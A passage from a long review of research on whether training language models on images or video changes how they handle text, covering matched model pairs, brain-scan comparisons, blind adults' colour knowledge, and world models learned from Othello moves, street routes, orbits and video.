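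The other problem is that Llama 3.2 responds to text identically to Llama 3.1, according to *Llama Herd Expands*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. A comment in a user's code on Hugging Face also states that the added layers take effect only when the model receives an image. If so, image training can't explain any of the gap. IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* instead reports slight improvements over Llama 3.1 in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, but these would hardly account for 9.5 points. Until someone explains the gap, this study is weak evidence that images improve a model's handling of text.

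### Reading in a brain scanner

Researchers can also compare models with brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in each part of the brain. If two words produce similar patterns in the brain and similar vectors in a model, the model resembles the brain in that respect.

*Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (Bavaresco and Fernández, 2025) compared word representations from language-only models with those from contrastive models, which learn to match text with images or audio. The language-only models were closer to people's fMRI responses. More surprisingly, they were also closer to a model of human experience built from people's ratings. One possible explanation is that a contrastive model needs to learn only enough about a caption to choose the right picture. To match a caption with a photograph of a kettle, it may not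 need to learn that kettles whistle or that people use them to make tea.

*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary sentences and models that generate text. Its data came from 52 native English speakers whose brains were scanned and eyes tracked while they read 148 sentences from five science and technology articles. The main model pairs were Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-LLM and DeepSeek-VL, and Mistral and Idefics2. Every model received only the text.

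The comparison relies on attention weights, which describe how much a transformer uses each earlier word when it updates the vector for a later one. Readers do something loosely similar when their eyes jump back to an earlier word, often to resolve an ambiguity or connect two parts of a sentence. The researchers used a model's attention weights to train one regression to predict how often readers jumped back between each pair of words, and another to predict the brain signal associated with those jumps. They tested each regression on an article it had not been trained on.

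Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL predicted the backward jumps modestly but significantly better than their text-only counterparts. Idefics2 and Mistral did not differ significantly. For brain activity averaged over the whole cortex, the difference within each pair was at most 0.0014 on a scale close to ordinary correlation. The researchers' equivalence test ruled out differences larger than 0.01, a limit they chose themselves.

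An average over all sentences could hide a benefit for visual ones. "A tea towel hangs beside a lit burner" describes something a reader can picture, while "The hypothesis remains untested" does not. To check this, the researchers fitted, for each reader,

$$D_s = \alpha + \beta V_s + \gamma L_s + \varepsilon_s.$$

Here $D_s$ is the vision-language model's advantage in predicting the brain signal for sentence s. $V_s$ is the sentence's visual strength, the average visual rating of its main words in the Lancaster Norms. $L_s$ is the number of word pairs, which corrects for sentence length, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the remaining error. A positive $\beta$ means the advantage grows as sentences become more visual.

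The effect was positive and significant for the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, but visual strength explained only an extra 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences. In a smaller Qwen2 pair, the effect was positive but not significant. This is some evidence that image-trained models process visual sentences in a slightly more human-like way, though the effect may depend on the model.

Images may not be the cause, either. These vision-language models had trained on between 225 billion and 1.4 trillion additional tokens, including a lot of text. Wu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the images from that of the extra training. Separating the two requires training the same model with and without images.

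### Why the comparisons disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much image training changed each language model. The developers of Idefics2 adapted Mistral by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. On the reading sentences, the two models' representations had a similarity of 0.952, compared with 0.897 for the Qwen2 pair and 0.810 for the DeepSeek pair, whose developers had continued training the whole language model. Only the pairs that had changed more showed any difference between the two models in how closely they resembled people. A null result from a pair like Mistral and Idefics2 may therefore mean only that images had little opportunity to change how the model represents text.

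The results also depend on which text-only model is used for comparison. In the table above, Yang and colleagues compare Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct with Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They also tested a version of Qwen2-7B that had been. Compared with that version, the vision model's lead on the questions doubles to 3.2 points, but its deficit on the adjectives grows from 0.3 points to 3.2.

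Results also depend on which sense a word describes, and an average over all the senses hides this. In Yang and colleagues' adjective test, the contrastive model CLIP scored highest on visual adjectives (75.4%), but on adjectives for the other senses it scored 65.1%, well below BERT's 74.7%. Learning to match captions to pictures seems to help a model tell "bright" from "dim" but not "sweet" from "sour".

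Brain studies vary in the same way. Wu, Ma and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bavaresco and others in which vision-language models matched people's brain responses to individual concepts better than language models did, especially when the concepts came with pictures. Image training probably has less opportunity to help with science articles. The whole cortex also responds to much more than visual meaning, so a small benefit in a few regions would barely change the average.

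### What people blind from birth know about appearance

Sighted people learn about colour from both sight and language, so we can't tell from their answers how much language alone would have taught them. People blind from birth offer another comparison, because they must have learned everything they know about colour without seeing it.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked sighted and blind adults to compare or sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. As Yang and colleagues also note, blind participants had significant difficulty grouping animals by colour.

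Blind and sighted people disagreed more about animals' colour than about any other dimension of their appearance. Yet sighted people find colour easier to describe than shape or texture, so it should have been easy for blind people if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering what others told them. Kim, Elli and Bedny therefore argue that blind people infer much of what they know from the kind of animal and how it lives. Someone who knows that bats are mammals and that they fly can infer that a bat has fur and is shaped something like a bird. But they can't infer that an elephant is grey from knowing what kind of animal it is.

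*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Bedny and others, 2021) found a similar contrast. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations for why objects have their colours. Blind people had evidently learned these reasons even when they didn't know a particular object's colour.

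These findings show that a person doesn't need sight to reason well about visible things. They are weaker evidence about text-only models because, as Yang and colleagues point out, blind people have other senses. A blind cook can learn the shape of a kettle by holding it, locate a lit burner from its heat and hiss, and feel how close a tea towel hangs to the stove. Text-only models lack such experience, which, as Harnad argues, gives the words in a description something to connect with.

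However, a model is trained on far more text than any person can read. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A fact that blind people seldom hear, such as the colour of a particular animal, may appear thousands of times in that text. Blind people's mistakes about colour are therefore poor evidence that a text-only model will make the same ones.

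## Training the same model with and without images

Developers usually train a vision-language model on extra text as well as images, so comparing it with its text-only relative doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Researchers can isolate that effect by training two models from scratch, one with images and one without, and keeping everything else the same. In *More Than Seeing*, the cleanest experiment of this kind, Wu and colleagues trained six matched pairs of models on the same words.

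### Blanks in place of pictures

The pairs range from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, which are the subset of a network's weights that each token uses. Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of documents that combine images with text, in the same order and with the same settings. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received the same blank vector in place of every image vector.

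Replacing the images with blanks keeps their captions in the training data, whereas the simpler option of leaving out the illustrated documents would remove the captions too. For example, if a document shows a red kettle above the words "a red kettle on a gas stove", a model that receives blanks in place of the picture can still learn from the caption that kettles may be red and belong on stoves. The blanks also keep the words at the same positions in the sequence and the amount of computation the same.

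The study's measure, which it calls the visual anchor gap, is the relative increase in loss without the images:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{blank}} - L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}}.$$

Both losses come from models of the same size after the same amount of training. If the model trained with images has a loss of 2.00 on some text and the model trained without images has a loss of 2.16, the gap is 8%. The model trained without images then assigns each correct token, on average, about 85% of the probability that the other model assigns it.

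The images made no measurable difference to how well a model predicted plain text. The gap stayed between −0.10% and +0.13% and averaged almost exactly zero. The images also didn't change the best balance between model size and training data for plain text.

The image-trained models had a lower loss on the text in illustrated documents at every compute budget. When Wu and colleagues chose the best model size for each budget, the gap grew from 3.4% at the smallest budget to 8.1% at the largest. They fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.256, which means ten times as much compute multiplies the gap by about 1.8. The budgets cover only about a 24-fold range, so the fit is weak evidence about much larger models.

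In this second result, the growing gap between the two models' losses shows that the picture became more useful for predicting captions as compute increased. The gap combines what a model learned from earlier images with what it gets from the current one. The blank-trained model has to predict captions for pictures it doesn't receive, so it would have a higher loss even if both models had learned the same things about kettles. To find out whether images changed what a model knows, researchers have to test both models on text alone.

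On 15 general language tests covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense, the largest model trained with images averaged 46.33% and its counterpart trained without them averaged 45.75%. The difference in averages was below one point at every model size. Differences on individual tests were larger and went in both directions. The largest image-trained model scored 4.3 points higher on questions about social situations and 4.2 points lower on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training on images seems unlikely to make a model worse at reasoning, so differences of this size on one test may just reflect chance variation between two training runs.

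### Spatial reasoning without a picture

Spatial reasoning is a good candidate for a text-based skill that training on images might improve. Wu and colleagues gave both models 15 text-only spatial tests. They collected four answers to each question and averaged the scores over six groups of tasks. The table gives the percentage correct at the end of training.

| Active parameters | With images | With blanks | Difference |
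|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 15.41 | 15.10 | +0.31 |
| 128 million | 24.28 | 20.66 | +3.62 |
| 340 million | 25.01 | 25.03 | −0.02 |
| 590 million | 28.13 | 26.97 | +1.16 |
| 874 million | 30.27 | 29.05 | +1.22 |
| 3 billion | 44.25 | 39.87 | +4.38 |

Model size affected performance far more than images did. The blank-trained models improved by almost 25 points from the smallest to the largest, so most of this ability developed from words alone. Images helped at five of the six sizes, but the benefit did not grow steadily with size. At 128 million parameters, most of the benefit came from geometry and everyday physics, while the blank-trained model was better at planning. At 3 billion, the benefit was largest in planning.

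The table below shows the six groups for the largest pair. The last column gives the difference averaged over 13 checkpoints, which are versions of the models saved at regular intervals during training.

| Task group | With images | With blanks | Final difference | Average during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to stack blocks | 27.6 | 21.0 | +6.6 | +5.2 |
| Locating objects in a described scene | 40.0 | 33.5 | +6.5 | +2.9 |
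| Geometry | 48.1 | 44.0 | +4.1 | +0.6 |
| Everyday physics | 61.2 | 57.5 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| Relations such as "left of" | 44.0 | 41.2 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Following routes | 44.6 | 42.0 | +2.6 | +3.0 |

At the end, the model trained with images did better on all six groups of tasks, but it was consistently ahead during training only on planning, locating objects and following routes. These tasks require a model to keep track of an arrangement or update it step by step. The other groups offer more ways to reach the answer through verbal rules or remembered facts. This plausibly explains the pattern, though Wu and colleagues say it doesn't establish a mechanism.

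The final difference of 4.38 points probably overstates the effect. The difference between the two largest models was close to zero after 150, 200 and 225 billion tokens, and averaged 1.9 points over training. Scores on some tests also jumped between checkpoints. On a test of recognising shapes from their coordinates, the image-trained model was 6.7 points behind after 300 billion tokens and 10.5 points ahead at the end, after 325 billion.

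The block-stacking test is the most informative because its answers are whole plans. A program carries out each plan and accepts it only if every move is legal and the finished tower is correct. One problem was to build a tower from ten separate blocks. The largest image-trained model wrote a correct 18-move plan and succeeded in all four attempts. The same model trained without images failed all four times, and its first plan ended after placing three blocks.

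The two models tended to fail differently. Each wrote 1,964 plans. The blank-trained model wrote 1,121 that were legal but did not reach the goal, and most of these were too short to have reached it. The image-trained model wrote 523 such plans, but it broke the rules in 882, compared with 427 for the blank-trained model, often by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it.

Wu and colleagues take this as consistent with a better grasp of the target arrangement. Another possible explanation is that the image-trained model tended to write longer plans, which would let it finish more towers but also give it more chances to make an illegal move.

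Models also sometimes reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one route problem, the largest image-trained model replaced a move down with a move right and misplaced several objects, but still named the correct destination. The researchers checked all 12 models' first responses to eight problems and found substantive errors in the reasoning behind nine of 27 correct answers.

The biggest weakness is that each model comes from a single training run. Collecting four answers to each question reduces random variation in the answers, but not the variation that comes from starting training with random weights. The largest image-trained model also scored slightly higher on the general language tests at 12 of the 13 checkpoints, so it may have been the luckier run. Training several pairs from different random starts would show how much of the spatial benefit is luck. For now, a small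 benefit for keeping track of arrangements seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

### What else changes when the images go

A model can be trained "without images" in several ways, and the choice affects the result. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu and colleagues, July 2026) used a simpler comparison. Its baseline trained only on the 250 billion tokens of plain text, so it lacked the captions as well as the images, and it trained with less compute in total.

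They tested the 3-billion-parameter models on mazes and maps described in text. The model trained on illustrated documents scored 41.43%, 5.5 points above the text-only baseline's 35.95%. But the baseline had scored 40.28% one checkpoint earlier, so much of this difference depends on when training stopped. *More Than Seeing* includes the same two tests with different prompts, and its image-trained model beat the blank-trained one by only 2.9 points. So some of the larger difference in July may have come from the captions, although chance could also explain it.

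The two papers appear to describe the same training run, since the language scores of the largest image-trained model match almost to the last digit at every checkpoint. They therefore don't replicate each other, but together they compare three training conditions on the 15 language tests. The model averaged 45.4% when trained with plain text only, 45.8% with captions and blanks, and 46.3% with captions and images. Each step is too small to distinguish from chance.

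Whether illustrated documents make a model better or worse at predicting plain text can depend on what the comparison holds constant. Wu and colleagues estimated that a model trained on three tokens of illustrated documents for every ten of plain text needs about 17% more total compute than a text-only model to reach the same loss on plain text. With a fixed compute budget, replacing some of the plain text with illustrated documents therefore makes the model slightly worse at predicting plain text. If the developer instead keeps all the plain text and adds the illustrated documents, compute rises by 30%, more than the 17% needed, and the model becomes slightly better.

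In the padding experiment, replacing the images with blanks did not change the loss on plain text, so this slight improvement probably came from the words in the illustrated documents, not the pictures.

*Beyond Language Modeling* avoids captions differently, by using video without any words. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus roughly as many tokens of video. The second model also had to predict the video, whereas the loss in both studies by Wu and colleagues counted only text. This gave the video more opportunity to affect the network. Tong and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

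The model trained with video did slightly better than the text-only model on web text like the training data, but slightly worse on a collection of notes that differed more from that data. Adding captioned images from the web instead of video gave the highest text perplexity of any mixture. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions cause this, because they differ from ordinary writing. The two caption sets that differed most from web text raised perplexity more than the third, which supports their explanation, but they compared only three sets.

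The default image encoder had already learned from captioned pictures, but models trained directly on raw pixels had the best text perplexity of all the visual formats tested. The encoder's earlier training therefore can't explain why the models kept their ability to predict text.

The results also differed slightly between networks. In the largest runs that measured the effect of compute, adding visual data lowered perplexity on web text from 13.6 to 13.3 in a standard network. Adding it raised perplexity from 12.0 to 12.3 in a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token to a few of many specialised parts. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so they are best read as no clear effect.

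*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, another study from Meta, gives a reason to be cautious about small improvements. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of visual data, and varied how complex the visual data was. The table shows the change in text perplexity relative to a model trained on the text alone.

| Visual data | Change in text perplexity |
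|---|---|
| Plain single-colour backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Training on plain backgrounds and random noise improved the model's predictions of text, while training on photographs and video made them slightly worse. Because a plain background contains no information about the things people write about, an improvement in language after visual training is not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned about the world from images.

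The study attributes the pattern to two opposing effects: training on two kinds of data helps in general, but the two kinds compete for the network's limited capacity, more so as the images become more complex. This doesn't fully explain why solid colours should help. All the study's experiments used one random seed, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Its video result also has the opposite sign from the one in *Beyond Language Modeling*, which used about ten times as many tokens and video without captions.

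In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), Wu and colleagues report comparing continued training on images of scientific pages with continued training on text extracted from the same documents. This design can show whether extraction loses useful information, such as layout or figures. It is less suited to testing perceptual grounding, because most of what a model gets from an image of a page is still writing.

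### Language helps vision more than vision helps language

Researchers have also run the reverse experiment, adding text to a model's visual training, and found much larger effects. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. After the same final training on questions about images, the models trained with added text scored higher on every kind of visual question. The biggest relative gains were on questions that require knowledge or reading text in an image.

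Those models also trained for longer, which could explain part of the gain. Tong and colleagues controlled for this by training every model on 100 billion tokens. They trained one only on questions about images. The others got 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images. Every mixed model answered questions about images better than the first model, so general text helped more than additional training on the task itself.

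One explanation is that language contains much of the structure that visual tasks need. *Physics* connects this idea with the Platonic representation hypothesis. The explanation fits the gains on knowledge questions, since knowing that gas burners are hot helps a model answer a question about a photograph of one. It fits some of the paper's other results less well. Replacing the web text with strings of a single repeated letter reduced the loss on generating images more than real text did. Some of the benefit to image generation must therefore come from something other than knowledge.

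Conversely, adding up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered the models' language scores. Like *Beyond Language Modeling*, the study attributes the drop to the captions. Training the models to generate images made little difference to how well they handled language or answered visual questions.

Average scores can hide what a model transfers from one task to another, so the study also tested single concepts. It used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, for which the researchers knew every object's colour, shape, size and position. Each model learned to draw a scene from a description and to answer questions about a scene. The researchers removed one concept from the training examples for one of these tasks. For example, a model might answer questions about yellow objects throughout training but never see one in its drawing examples.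 The researchers then asked it to draw something yellow.

The models could not transfer what they had learned about colours and shapes between answering questions and drawing, in either direction. For example, a model that had learned yellow only from questions could not draw it. What they learned about spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects carried over partly from questions to drawing. From drawing to questions, only counting improved, and only slightly.

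Learning to draw the missing colour or shape had still changed the network in a way that helped with questions about it, though the first test did not reveal this. The researchers next trained the models briefly on examples that included the missing colour or shape. Models that had already learned to draw it became able to answer questions about it much faster than models that had never encountered it, and their accuracy, averaged over this extra training, was 13 to 27 points higher.

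A model trained with images and one trained without them can score equally on a text test and still differ internally, and the difference may appear only after more training. Equal scores in the other experiments in this section are therefore weak evidence that images left a model's representations unchanged. The complete failure to transfer may not generalise, because the artificial world is tiny and yellow comes up in far more contexts in real language than in these tasks.

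### Learning from ten million words

All the experiments so far used at least tens of billions of tokens of text. Children learn to talk from far fewer words, while looking at much of what people are talking about. Images might therefore matter more for a model trained on very little text. In 2024, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas reported such a result in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, and the question has since become a regular theme of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears.

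BabyLM had a separate track for models that also learned from images, but it produced few successes and the organisers have since dropped it. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) summarises the results. Most entries did not beat the baselines. Several teams took a text model and continued training it on captions, which sometimes damaged its language ability because captions are a poor sample of English. A 2025 entry beat earlier baselines but fell behind on grammar, and its developers had to merge it with a text-only model to recover the loss. In the large experiments, too, captions seemed to hurt more than images.

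Bylinina therefore gave a model visual information without any captions at all. A language model normally starts training with a random vector for each token. She replaced some of these with vectors computed from pictures, in four steps:

1. She took 563,000 regions of images that people had labelled with words, such as the part of a photograph that shows a banana.
2. An image encoder that had never trained on text computed a vector for each region.
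3. She averaged the vectors of all the regions labelled with the same word.
4. She used this average, rescaled, as the starting vector for that word's tokens.

From then on, the model trained only on text, learning to fill in hidden words in a corpus of about 10 million words. The baseline was identical except that all its vectors started out random. As in the padding experiment, both models trained on the same words, but here the visual information was added before training and none was added later.

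Only about 10% of the distinct words in the text labelled an image region, but they are common and make up 85% of the running text. Concrete words such as "banana" were much more likely to have pictures than abstract ones.

The visual start made no consistent difference on most of the standard BabyLM tests, including those of grammar. The main exception was COMPS, which tests whether a model knows the properties of things, such as that a banana is yellow. The gain averaged only 1.3 points, but it appeared in all nine combinations of image encoder and vocabulary size that Bylinina tried. She also repeated one combination with three random seeds. Among the tests scored without further training, COMPS was the only one on which the visual start helped with every seed.

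She then rebuilt an existing test that covers only visual properties (colour, material, size and shape). Each question has two sentences, such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", and the model is correct if it gives the sensible one a higher probability. The visual start raised accuracy by 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points in the three repeats. The advantage appeared within the first million words, lasted to the end of training, and was largest for colour.

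This effect is small, but the evidence for it is much better than for the 4.38 points in *More Than Seeing*, because it held up when repeated. Its cause is less clear. If the pictures taught the model about particular things, the gain should be larger for words that had pictures. Pairs of nouns that both had pictures did gain more, about 3 points compared with about 1 for other pairs, but words with pictures are also the most frequent words in the text. When Bylinina compared pairs of similar frequency, the gains were almost equal, at 1.2 and 1.0 points. She also tested this by adding pictures for words that had lacked them, but frequency confounded that test too.

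The labels are also an imperfect guide to which words benefited, because a word without pictures could still start training with partly visual vectors. About three quarters of the nouns without pictures contained a piece, such as a syllable, that had received a visual vector from another word.

The experiment shows directly that visual information can have a lasting effect on a model's representations. At the end of training, the word vectors still carried a measurable trace of the pictures, even for function words such as prepositions, which had appeared in longer phrases labelling image regions. The model also became better at filling in these function words when they were hidden, but none of the tests showed any benefit from these changes. Overall, lasting changes in representation were much more widespread than improvements in ability.

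### How far the results carry

For facts such as the colour of a banana, a reasonable reading of the small and large experiments is that images help a model trained on little text and stop mattering once it has been trained on enough. Such a fact may appear only a few times, if at all, in ten million words, but it appears constantly in hundreds of billions. *More Than Seeing* also fits this reading, since it found no steady benefit from images on questions about everyday physics.

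But if pictures made up for missing text, the rarest words should have gained most. In the smallest experiment, they gained nothing on Bylinina's test, and both models scored close to chance. Rare words seldom had pictures, so training with pictures couldn't have helped much with them, and the prediction remains untested.

No one has given the same tests to matched models at both scales. The small experiment found a benefit for properties of objects, while the large one found a possible benefit for a different ability, keeping track of arrangements. More text may stop improving a model's knowledge of banana colours long before it stops improving its tracking of routes and towers, since people state colours outright but rarely describe every step of rearranging a shelf.

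Even the largest models in these comparisons are small, with up to 3 billion active parameters and hundreds of billions of training tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. The results may not hold at larger scales, because Tong and colleagues found that in standard networks, the best amount of visual data grows faster with compute than the best amount of text. They estimate that a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 14 times as much visual data, relative to text, as a model with 1 billion.

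That estimate comes from models that learned to generate images, so it may not apply to models that only take images as input. If it does, *More Than Seeing* gives its larger models too few images, because it trains every model on the same mixture of text and images, and the shortfall grows with model size. The near-zero effect on plain text could then partly reflect this shortage. It could equally be the true effect, and a matched pair of models trained with several times as much visual data would help to distinguish these explanations.

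## World models learned from sequences and from video

Matched pairs of models can show how much images add to a test score, but not whether either model has learned the system its training data describes. Suppose a model's input describes someone moving a kettle to the back burner and a pan to the front. The model might only learn which words tend to come next, or it might track where the kettle and pan are. Tracking them requires a world model, an internal representation of a system's states and how they change that can be used for prediction.

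Researchers look for world models using small systems with exact rules, such as board games, street maps and orbits, because nobody can write down the full state of every scene described in web text.

### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves, with each move represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols. The training data didn't include the board, the rules, or even the fact that square C4 lies below B4.

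After training on 20 million randomly played games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to recover the contents of each square (empty, black or white) from the model's vectors. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much less often than on an untrained model. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained model.

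The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, and no single direction corresponds to black. Labelling discs as "mine" or "yours" raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6%.

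To check that the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the model's vectors until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding a vector at each layer.

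In the second half of a game, though, the model often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board doesn't fully explain how it finds them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

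This is strong evidence that predicting symbols can produce a world model that the predictions depend on. But Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it.

### Directions through Manhattan

A model can predict legal moves while tracking little of the game's state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

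They proposed a stricter test called sequence compression. If two different routes lead to the same intersection, and the destination is the same, then the same directions should be possible from there. Let $A(s)$ be the set of continuations that a model accepts after route s, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. For two routes to the same place, the score is

$$C(s_1, s_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(s_1) \subseteq A(s_2) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

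The test is strict, since the score is zero if the model accepts even one continuation after the first route but not after the second. A companion test, sequence distinction, checks whether the model accepts different continuations after routes to different places.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of directions through Manhattan, such as "N, NW, E", each preceded by an origin and a destination. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The last column of the table gives the percentage of routes that were valid when, at 10% of steps, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

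| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | ~100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Altered shortest paths | ~100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models seemed excellent when judged only on predicting the next turn. The two trained on shortest paths nearly always failed after detours. The random-walk model did far better, but only 51% of its routes were valid when detours came at 75% of steps. The map the researchers drew from its routes had streets with impossible orientations. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the actual street map.

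Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal vectors and reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. For each intersection, they averaged the vectors recorded there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the model used the vector directions that represented intersections. They edited the model's vectors to place the taxi at a different intersection, one step from its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new location. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used the vector directions for random intersections instead.

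The model got lost despite having this map because thousands of intersections share a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true location weakened, the direction for a wrong intersection could become the most active and lead to an illegal turn. This happened most on long rides that were still far from their destination, and such rides were very rare in training.

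The same weakness accounts for part of the poor compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the model's vectors identified the correct shared intersection after both routes, although 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. Strengthening the representation of the correct location at every step raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Much of the failure remains unexplained, but there is convincing evidence that the random-walk model has a good internal map, although it sometimes fails to track its location.

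The shortest-path models don't have such a map. The same method located the taxi reliably at only 13% and 17% of intersections. Othello shows a similar pattern. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, a model trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Skilled players and efficient drivers visit only a small part of what the rules allow, so their records may teach a model less about the rules than random play does. (The random data sets were also larger, which probably helped.)

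### Accurate orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well and still fail to transfer what it has learned to a related problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

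$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. If the model had learned orbits through Newtonian mechanics, it should need only a few examples to learn this.

Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

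The test may be harder than it looks. The formula includes the planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions contains little information about that mass. But this doesn't explain why the formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the coordinates. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The model therefore started training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it never fully learned their order. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate.

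They then varied how many past positions the model could use. A planet's next position depends only on the force and its current motion, and two recent positions are enough to determine both. The table shows how well linear probes could recover two kinds of quantity.

| Past positions available | Forces ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

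With 100 positions, the model apparently fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two, it represented forces, as Newton did. The 100-position version predicted more accurately, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have favored the one that represented force less well.

Liu and colleagues show that the same observations can lead to different world models, depending on how a model is built. But they used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues, with a single planet and a fixed strength of gravity. Their evidence also comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the two-position model would apply Newton's law to a new task.

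### Predicting video in representation space

Video contains much that lists of moves and coordinates leave out, but a model still has to learn what matters in it. For example, a model that predicts every pixel in the next second of a video of a boiling kettle has to include the exact shape of the steam, which is practically impossible to predict. Its loss counts errors about the steam along with errors about the kettle.

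V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, avoids this by predicting representations instead of pixels. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that LeCun proposed.) Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*:

1. The training program hides large blocks of a short video clip.
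2. An encoder computes vectors for the visible parts.
3. A predictor uses these to estimate the vectors for the hidden parts.
4. A second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, computes the actual vectors for the hidden parts.

Training reduces the difference between the estimated and actual vectors,

$$L = \lVert p(f(V_{\text{visible}})) - \bar{f}(V_{\text{hidden}}) \rVert_1,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $p$ the predictor, $\bar{f}$ the slowly updated copy, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ the sum of the absolute differences. The encoder can leave out the exact shape of the steam and keep the kettle's position, which is easier to predict. In principle it could also leave out everything, since identical vectors for every video would reduce the loss to zero. The slowly updated copy is there partly to prevent this.

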